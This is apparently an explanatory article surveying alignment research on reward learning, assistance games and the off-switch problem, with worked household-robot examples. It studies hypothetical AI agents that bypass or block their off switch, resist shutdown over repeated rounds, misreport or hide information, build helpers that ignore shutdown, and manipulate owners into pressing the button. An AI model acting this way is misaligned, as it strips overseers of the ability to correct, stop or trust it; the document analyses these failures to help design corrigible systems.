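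The household robot could influence its owner's answer by how it words the question. Suppose the owner says yes to "Shall I clear up this mess?" whatever the papers are, but answers "Have you finished with these papers?" correctly. If the robot treats any yes as proof of R1, it expects 10 points from asking the leading question and only 9.4 from the neutral one, before costs. A robot that understands the effect of the wording learns nothing from the leading question. Its probability for R1 stays at 0.9 and shredding is still worth 7, so it prefers the neutral question.

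Armstrong and colleagues propose making learning uninfluenceable by defining the right reward counterfactually, for example as the reward people would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can tamper with what people actually write, but it learns nothing from this about what they would have written. However, designers must specify the learning process rigorously in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while the agent is running will be riggable.

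### Questions that leave out the right answer

An honest answer to a neutral question can still mislead the robot if the right reward isn't among the candidates. If an owner wants nobody to touch the desk but can only answer "rubbish" or "work in progress", they will pick "work in progress", and the robot will confidently box the papers. Offering "neither" as an answer would at least show the robot that a candidate is missing.

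Mindermann and colleagues produced this kind of false confidence in an experiment. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but the agent considered only rewards in which each feature counted separately. Its uncertainty fell as the simulated designer answered its questions, yet it behaved badly in new environments. When the researchers let the agent consider rewards that depended on combinations of features, the same simple kind of question worked well.

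The person must also be able to judge the options. A picture of the coin was enough in CoinRun, but a rater who sees only part of what happened may confidently choose the wrong option. Active inverse reward design also can't learn about features missing from the training environment, such as lava. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing the environments as well as the questions, so that such features appear before the agent has to deal with them.

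## Do assistance games handle an unknown goal better?

An agent that asks questions treats its owner as a source of evidence. In an assistance game, the owner is also a player, who knows that the agent is learning and can act to help it learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game formally.

### Two players and one payoff

Before play begins, chance draws a starting state and a reward parameter θ, which encodes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both see the current state s, choose actions a_H and a_R, and see what the other did. They then receive the same payoff,

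R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

The robot can base its actions only on the states and actions it has seen, not on the rewards. Its fixed aim from the start is to maximise the human's reward. If it learns that the human wants coffee, it makes coffee for the human rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

After each human action, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its probability for each θ, based on how likely the human's policy was to produce that action under that θ. A solution is the pair of policies for the two players with the highest expected total payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some best pair depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at them. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than most cooperative games with private information, though it is still hard. Malik, Palaniappan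 and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed another exponential factor from the difficulty and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

Ordinary IRL assumes that the human acts as if the robot weren't there. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why a good partner would take the robot into account. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.49.

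| Human makes | Worth | Robot's average θ | Robot makes | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 |

Making two staples would earn the human 0.02 points more than making one of each item, but it would teach the robot less about what the human wants. If the human makes one of each, the robot's work is worth 4.1 points more. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot infers from that choice that θ is in this range.

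Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map, with 500 different rewards. The robot behaved better afterwards when the demonstrations were planned as lessons than when they were expert demonstrations. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas. The simulated teacher knew how the robot learned, but real owners may not.

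### Learning and acting together

Most reward-learning systems learn a reward in one stage and optimise it in a second. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that merging the stages produces useful behaviour that designers would otherwise have to add by hand. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy and hasn't said which filling she wants. It makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until she is free to answer.

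The household robot can reason the same way when its owner is out. If it is 90% sure that the papers are clutter, asking before it acts is worth 1.4 points more than shredding them. It washes the dishes and waits for the owner unless waiting would lose more than 1.4 points. Meanwhile, it keeps the papers intact because the owner's answer would be useless without them. In the off-switch game, similar reasoning can lead an uncertain robot to accept being switched off.

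*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2020) found that neural networks trained to play an assistance game developed ways to ask for and share information.

The advantage depends on the human continuing to provide information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the human stops, the best robot policy maximises the reward for the average θ, as a Bayesian agent with a fixed posterior does.

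The owner's goal, θ, is set by chance before play, so the robot can't gain by steering the owner towards an easier one. It also gains nothing by making its work look better than it is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software on a machine with logging switched off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the human's best choice is to do nothing, for 0 points. With a log, the human runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging on and reveals its failures, whereas RLHF can train an assistant to hide them.

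### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

Until 2025, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400, set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human and the assistant can both place and break blocks to build a house, but only the human sees the blueprint. The shared reward is +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

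Laidlaw and colleagues first tried training the assistant with PPO. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They suspect that PPO worked poorly because the assistant had to learn to guess the goal and to act on that guess at the same time from one noisy signal.

AssistanceZero separates these tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a system that taught itself to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and the score, but an assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor what the goal is. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict both. For the goal, it gives a probability for every type of block at every location. The search then works as follows:

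1. It picks a promising action for the assistant.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the payoff by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. It continues for several moves, then uses the result to revise the value of the opening action.

If the network gives a 70% chance that a plank belongs somewhere, placing one there has an average immediate payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the average is −0.2, so the assistant does better by waiting.

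Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with a simulated human on houses it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO version received rewards only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by keeping the human from building. AssistanceZero did just as well when they switched off the search after training, so its lead doesn't come from extra computation during the test. But it contributed nothing without a memory of past actions.

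Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what a human builder would do next, much as code-completion tools do. The other was trained further on recordings of an expert human assistant. With a more realistic simulated human, these assistants saved about 5 of the 245 actions the human needed when working alone, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. The comparison somewhat favors AssistanceZero, because the expert recordings covered only nine building sessions. They did not test full RLHF, because a rater could hardly judge a single step to the left or right in isolation.

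In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house alone and with three assistants, in random order and after a practice round. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and a human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones.

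### What the 2026 theory guarantees

There is no proof that AssistanceZero plays well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, but for a simpler game that repeats over T rounds. In each round, the human sees that round's preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

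Assistance games are hard to solve because there are so many possible policies. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response to each human action. The human picks the item that best suits the current preference. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has good ones, and efficient methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

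They measure success by assistance regret,

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned),

with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Their algorithms keep this below an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 0.03 points per round. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the growth falls to √T, or 0.001 points per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best reward, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

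This guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, and that algorithm must seldom change strategy so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, but the original game does not allow this, and many real tasks provide no such signal.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a single human action reveals the goal. In one example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds a block before the robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot gives A a probability of 0.2, but the human wants A and places a block at the side.

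A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that someone who wanted B would have made this move half the time, so its probability for A rises only to 1/3. It therefore puts its block on top and completes B. If the human had started on top instead, the robot would have been certain of B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3, no move by the human will lead it to build A.

A robot reasons differently if it expects the human to teach it. It assumes that someone who wanted B would have started on top to make the goal obvious, so it concludes that a block at the side means A and completes A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and sending the signal loses nothing. They call the robot corrigible because the human can always redirect it, which is a narrower property than accepting shutdown.

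### When the robot misjudges the person

In the same example, a robot that expects to be taught can misread a human who isn't teaching. If the human wants B, either position is correct, so they might put a block at the side without meaning it as a signal. The robot would then become certain that the human wants A and build the wrong shape, whereas the ordinary IRL robot would have built B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that the teaching-aware robot at least gives the human a way to get either shape, but a person has to know the convention to use it.

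Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their best pair of policies assumes the players can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which they called clearly infeasible in reality.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how much an assistant's performance depends on the simulated human it trains with. Real people working alone finished 42% of a house in five minutes. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward finished about 96%, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. Simulated humans that only imitated recordings of people were too slow, finishing 13% to 18%. The best assistants trained with simulated humans that combined imitation with planning and finished 44%. The recordings came from five people over 18 sessions, so a useful human model doesn't necessarily need much data, at least for a narrow task.

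People may also still be learning what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options whose value the person learns only by trying them. People who choose better alone don't always do better with the robot's help, because the robot benefits most from choices that reveal what the person has learned.

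*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase how much the person's actions influence what happens next, without inferring the person's goal. This avoids errors from inferring the wrong goal, but greater influence is only a stand-in for what the person wants.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

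The standard game assumes that both players see everything. Emmons and colleagues drop this assumption and find three reasons why an assistant with exactly the human's goals might choose an action that shows the human less, even when another action with the same effects would show more.

An assistant may hide information from a user because it has no other way to share what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on the user's machine. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, because a user who knows this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. If the assistant can explain itself freely, it never needs to hide anything for this reason.

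An assistant may also have an incentive to misreport information so that it can learn the user's preferences. If a user always picks the better of two computers, a choice between two similar machines reveals little. The assistant could misreport one of them to see which kind the user prefers, then use the answer in later decisions. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the user and the assistant can communicate freely.

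Hiding information can also prevent mistakes. A user has to choose between two settings, one of which is worth nothing. The other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so the user expects it to be worth 4. If the user follows the usual model of noisy choice, with its rationality parameter at 1, the results are

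- manual: ½ × 1/(1 + e⁻¹) + ½ × 7/(1 + e⁻⁷) ≈ 3.86
- summary: 4/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 3.93

The summary is the better choice under this model because the model predicts that people who know the stakes are small will choose wrongly 27% of the time. An assistant that relied on this model would withhold the manual even from a user who would have read it correctly.

In a simulated shopping game, Emmons and colleagues found that hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no private information. The more private information it had, the more products it was best to hide, up to a point. The assistant hides these products to help the shopper, but an outsider could easily confuse this with deception. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose when they filter information and let users turn the filter off.

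### Values that don't fit on one scale

Assistance games assume that there is a θ to discover. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that this is a moral assumption presented as a modelling choice. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no single score can represent them all, and more data won't reveal the correct weights because there are none. An agent could keep several scores, but it must still choose one action. Spizzirri argues that it then has to weigh the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time.

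If the owner has no settled view on how to trade tidiness against the freedom to leave things lying about, their choices will be inconsistent. A robot that assumes a fixed θ will treat the inconsistency as noise and may grow confident in a compromise the owner never held. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow for changing preferences by letting θ vary from round to round, but within each round every outcome still has a single score.

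The objection is weaker for narrow jobs with a definite goal, such as building a house from a blueprint. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. The argument mainly concerns autonomous systems that change the world in which people first stated their values.

### From blocks to general assistants

The Minecraft results show that an assistant can act usefully on a goal it has only partly worked out, even when it can't list every possible goal. But during training, the program could score any house perfectly by comparing every block with the true blueprint, which the assistant didn't know. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's expectations about what people build were roughly right.

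Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version of assistance games for language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the goals would come from a large set of written task descriptions. One language model would simulate the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge would see the task description, so an assistant that fooled the simulated user without completing the task would still score badly. Training this way would also give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions over a long conversation.

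However, the judge would be a learned reward model, with whatever mistakes it shares with other models. It would also have to interpret the descriptions. If the description is "tidy the study", with no mention of manuscripts, the judge has to guess what the user wants done with the papers on the desk, and the assistant will learn to match that guess. Programming is a more promising place to start, because tests hidden from the simulated user can reward an assistant for fixing bugs the user would never notice.

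## Does uncertainty make an agent accept being switched off?

An agent that is sure of its goal has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever the goal is, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI whose owner tells it to make as many paperclips as possible and later wants staples instead. The AI won't cooperate, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. By contrast, the robot in an assistance game wants whatever its owner wants and isn't sure what that is, so the owner's decision to switch it off is useful evidence.

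### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can:

- act at once and bypass the switch, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

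The human and the robot share the payoff. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so the robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. Waiting never does worse than the alternatives, because the human picks the better outcome in each case, whereas a robot on its own has to make one choice for all cases. The gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

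Suppose the household robot has no box, so it can only shred the papers or leave them. It is 90% sure that they are clutter, in which case U is +10. If they are a manuscript, U is −20. Shredding them at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. Waiting for the owner is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the owner stops the robot if the papers are a manuscript. The robot therefore gains 2 points on average by leaving its switch alone.

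This works only if the robot understands that the owner's choice depends on U. If the robot instead thought that being switched off was unrelated to U, like being struck by lightning, and expected to stay on with probability q, waiting would be worth 7q, which is never more than 7.

### How reliable the owner has to be

Real owners sometimes make the wrong choice. If they do so a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e, which is more than 7 only if e is below about 18%. This limit falls sharply as the robot grows more confident.

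| Probability that the papers are clutter | Acting alone | Waiting for a perfect owner | Gain | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfect owner and loses by waiting for any other.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action,

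Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's choice responds to U, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices carry information, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example of a case where the second term is larger is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

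Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot to have any beliefs about U, and the human to make mistakes at different rates for good and bad actions. Compared with acting alone, waiting is better if the harm that the human prevents outweighs the benefit that the human blocks. At the desk, this means that

2 × P(owner stops a bad shredding) > 9 × P(owner stops a good one).

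A careless owner who catches only a tenth of the bad shreddings but never stops a good one passes this test, 0.2 to 0. A nervous owner who catches every bad shredding but also stops a quarter of the good ones fails it, 2 to 2.25. An owner who presses the switch too readily can therefore give the robot a stronger reason to bypass the switch than an owner who rarely presses it.

A designer might try to preserve the robot's incentive to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, this strengthened that incentive but made the robot less useful, because it became worse at choosing which action to propose. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. When it had more actions to choose from, it lost more value for the same increase in its incentive to wait.

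### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

The original objection describes an AI whose designers make it uncertain about its "ideal target", then tell it to allow a shutdown because they know something about the target that it doesn't. But the AI seems to have a better option. It can avoid the shutdown, learn all it can about the target by observing people, and then pursue the target as it now understands it. Once it has fully updated, it has no further reason to defer. The objection is stronger for an AI that is much more capable than people, because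 it expects to achieve far more by staying on, whichever candidate target is right, and can also learn faster while it is running.

Suppose the household robot could block its switch and read its owner's letters, which would show for certain whether the papers are a manuscript. This plan is worth 9 points, the same as waiting for an owner who never makes a mistake. If the owner errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 8.45, and the robot does better by blocking the switch. The robot is just as uncertain about the papers as before, but the owner's decision is no longer its best source of information.

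A commenter on the LessWrong post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* grants that uncertainty matters only while the agent has something left to learn, but doesn't find this objection very compelling. One reply is that an agent with the right reward needs less correction. The robot that reads the letters shreds only papers the owner doesn't want, so the blocked switch does no harm in this case, and the robot avoids the mistakes the owner makes 5% of the time.

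The reply assumes that the agent learns the right reward. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), a co-author accepts that deference may be unnecessary if an AI has learned someone's preferences perfectly, but worries about an AI that is wrongly convinced it has. If the AI is wrongly certain that a person loves vanilla ice cream, hearing them ask for chocolate won't change its mind. It may decide that they are biased against admitting to such plain tastes. In the original example of fully updated deference, no evidence can lead the AI to people's real utility function either, because it considers only three others.

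### When the agent learns the wrong reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of games in which a single programming error removes the robot's reason to obey. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a plus sign instead of a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human says.

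In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which leads to a loss of 50 points and lowers the average by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

Giving the human a chance to order a shutdown before the harm occurs doesn't help. According to the faulty formula, the risky action is good for either value of θ, so no sensible person would order a shutdown. The robot therefore dismisses the order as one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make. Learning θ exactly wouldn't help either, because the robot would conclude that the action was worth 54 points.

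Carey then tried some repairs:

- **Forcing the robot to obey a shutdown order** raises the average result to 0.9. The human asks for the safe action and shuts down any robot that does something else. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route, in case the human orders a shutdown by mistake.
- **Paying the robot a large reward for shutting down** makes the sound robots shut down too, so they achieve nothing.
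- **Paying it exactly what it expects to earn by carrying on** works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little. It fails if avoiding the switch earns the robot even a trivial amount, for instance because it can put the switch's parts to another use.

The off-switch theorems don't rule out these failures, because they assume the robot has the correct posterior. Carey points out a wrong prior could cause the same trouble as the wrong sign. People need an off switch most when something else in the system has gone wrong, so Carey considers the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

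*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves one of those theorems. In its model, the human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. A robot that has a correct model and acts on its posterior mean reward never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the first robot does better than the obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are optimal.

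Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with incorrect models and found that including irrelevant features was much safer than omitting relevant ones. The true reward depended on ten features. Robots whose models omitted some of these disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra features were more obedient than those with the exact model, and did just as well in the long run.

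A small example shows why missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose a robot knows of two features, and its three options score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. The middle option is never better than both of the others, whatever weights the robot gives the features. The owner may order it for a good reason involving a third feature, but a robot that considers only the first two can't find any weights that explain why the owner would prefer it.

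The simplest learner, a robot that acted on the single reward that best fitted the orders, made the same choices even if it misjudged how error-prone the human was. The same misjudgment could cause the robot that averaged over a posterior to make worse choices.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the ordered action is the best one under the reward that best fits that order alone. If too many orders fail this check, the robot treats its model as possibly wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, the check helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

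Carey describes a fault that the check would miss. A robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect. When the robot starts to act on its own, it carries out the bad action every time, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

### Repeated tasks and the price of asking

Even with a correct model, the result depends on how the game is set up. Freedman and Gleave changed the game's assumptions one at a time and argued from examples that small, realistic changes could make the result fail.

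The original game lasts for one round. Suppose instead that it lasts for 100, and that the robot has two possible actions, worth −1 and 1 to the human each time. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. In a single round it would comply, since it would know that the action is worth no more than 0. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the other action next. Freedman and Gleave remove this incentive to resist shutdown by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the action without ordering a shutdown. If the human still orders a shutdown, the robot can infer that it has nothing useful left to do.

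The fix depends on the human giving the right reply, which is harder for longer plans. If people wrongly reject good plans 10% of the time, a robot that accounts for this may sometimes ignore a shutdown order. The human could instead judge one small step at a time, but then the number of questions grows in proportion to the task's length.

In the original game, interrupting the human has no downside. If it did, a sufficiently confident robot would act without giving even a perfect owner the chance to object, just as it stops asking questions. Most people would want a robot to do this at least sometimes. Freedman and Gleave imagine a robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up each mug or touches each cushion, and call it practically useless.

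Freedman and Gleave add that the agents in their examples usually fail mildly. After a shutdown order, these agents tend to pause or seek more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. How reassuring this is depends on the robot's model, since Carey's faulty robot carries out the action that the human is trying to stop.

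### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational human, feedback that carries no penalty, and a shared payoff. It finds that the robot's best policy can still involve bypassing the switch.

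Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has obtained code for the job. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

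| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A user with version 1.0 expects an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 points and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects an average of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 points and agrees. Each version has half the users, so this policy is worth an average of 1 point.

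Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks first only when the code is modern. Running legacy code earns an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With modern code, users of 1.0 refuse and users of 2.0 agree, for an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The policy is worth (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4 points, and Garber and colleagues show that it is the best available. It works partly because a user who knows the policy can tell from the request that the code is modern, which would be impossible if the assistant always asked.

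If the assistant could say which kind of code it had, always waiting would be worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2 points, and it would have no reason to bypass the user. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed. The same is true if the human already knows everything the assistant does. But if the assistant knows everything the human does, it never needs to defer.

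A second version of the game shows that the assistant does not always defer more as the human learns more. The game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. Users of 1.0 and 1.1 see the same digit and refuse because their average payoff from running the code is poor, while users of 2.0 agree. If the assistant has code A, waiting earns (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1 and running it at once earns (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3, so the assistant waits. It also waits if it has code B.

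Now let the user see the full version number. For users of 1.1, running unknown code is worth (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 on average, so they start agreeing to run it, which is a mistake if the code is A. Waiting with code A now earns only (0 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, so the assistant does better by running it without asking. With code B it still waits, because the better-informed users now make the right choice every time. The overall payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant defers half as often.

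The extra information made users better at judging code B and worse at judging code A, because they still didn't know which one they had. Better communication can backfire in a similar way if it is still limited. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant always waits, but almost never waits once it is allowed one more possible message.

The assistant in these games bypasses users only when doing so raises the users' average payoff, so this isn't obviously a mistake. Garber and colleagues answer that a single payoff number may leave out some of what people care about, so maximising it could be a poor reason to avoid shutdown. They don't know how often situations like these games arise in practice.

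### Learned preferences and several agents

Nearly all of this evidence consists of proofs and constructed examples. Milli and colleagues' experiments used simulated people, and most versions of the off-switch game assume the robot has some amount of uncertainty.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) takes the robot's uncertainty from a working preference learner. In its running example, a robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto from their choices between pairs of recipes. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every possible amount. The robot can then make a new recipe at once, do nothing, or let the person decide. When the person sometimes confuses recipes of similar quality, the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their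 tastes. This result agrees with the simpler game, although the people are still simulated.

Adding a second robot can change the pattern. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) calculated what two robots would do if each could either act or ask a human to choose for it. When the robots were unsure which of two tasks they faced, but their interests agreed in both, they both asked the human across a range of beliefs and human error rates. When they were unsure whether their interests conflicted, the results were harder to predict. In some cases, a robot became more likely to ask as the human became less reliable, because its best choice also depended on what the other robot would do.

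These calculations apply to agents that find the best policy for their game. Garber and colleagues caution that learning algorithms that fail to find it may behave differently, so a trained system could defer more or less than the theory predicts.

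## Can an agent accept correction without being uncertain?

A robot that defers because it is unsure will stop deferring once it is sure, even if it is wrong. Some researchers have therefore tried to build agents that accept correction whatever they believe about the reward.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. They ask five things of the utility function, the score that the agent maximises:

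1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious approach of penalising each kind of resistance, because an agent that still has a reason to resist would look for methods the penalties don't cover.

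### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Suppose the household robot gets 10 points for cleaning and none if its owner shuts it down, and there is a 50% chance of shutdown. Blocking the shutdown button, with a 1-point penalty, raises its expected score from 5 to 9. If the designer instead gives it 20 points for shutting down, it scores higher by alarming its owner into pressing the button. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, considers this less dangerous than blocking the button, because an AI whose goal was to shut down would switch itself off if it escaped human control, instead of harming people.

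To remove both incentives, the payment has to match what the robot would have earned by carrying on. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced this idea with a scenario in which a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent takes an action a, sees whether anyone presses the button, and acts again. Let N be its normal utility and S a utility that rewards proper shutdown. The agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

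f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The expected score is then E[N | no press, a] with or without a press, so the agent won't give up any expected score to change the chance of a press. After a press, f(a) is already fixed, so the agent maximises S and shuts down.

However, the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent is building a helper, and making the helper obey shutdown commands takes slightly more work.

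| Helper | N if no press | S if press | Compensation f | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores shutdown | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The robot builds the helper that ignores shutdown, because the compensation cancels the 1,000-point penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't accept any loss to keep the shutdown mechanism working, which violates the fourth requirement.

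The agent can also gain by managing the news, which here means influencing when the shutdown button is pressed. In the paper's example, the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from watching the toss is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the agent's expected score rises to 10. It therefore arranges its own shutdown after bad luck, and by the same reasoning it would dismantle anything that caused a shutdown after good luck.

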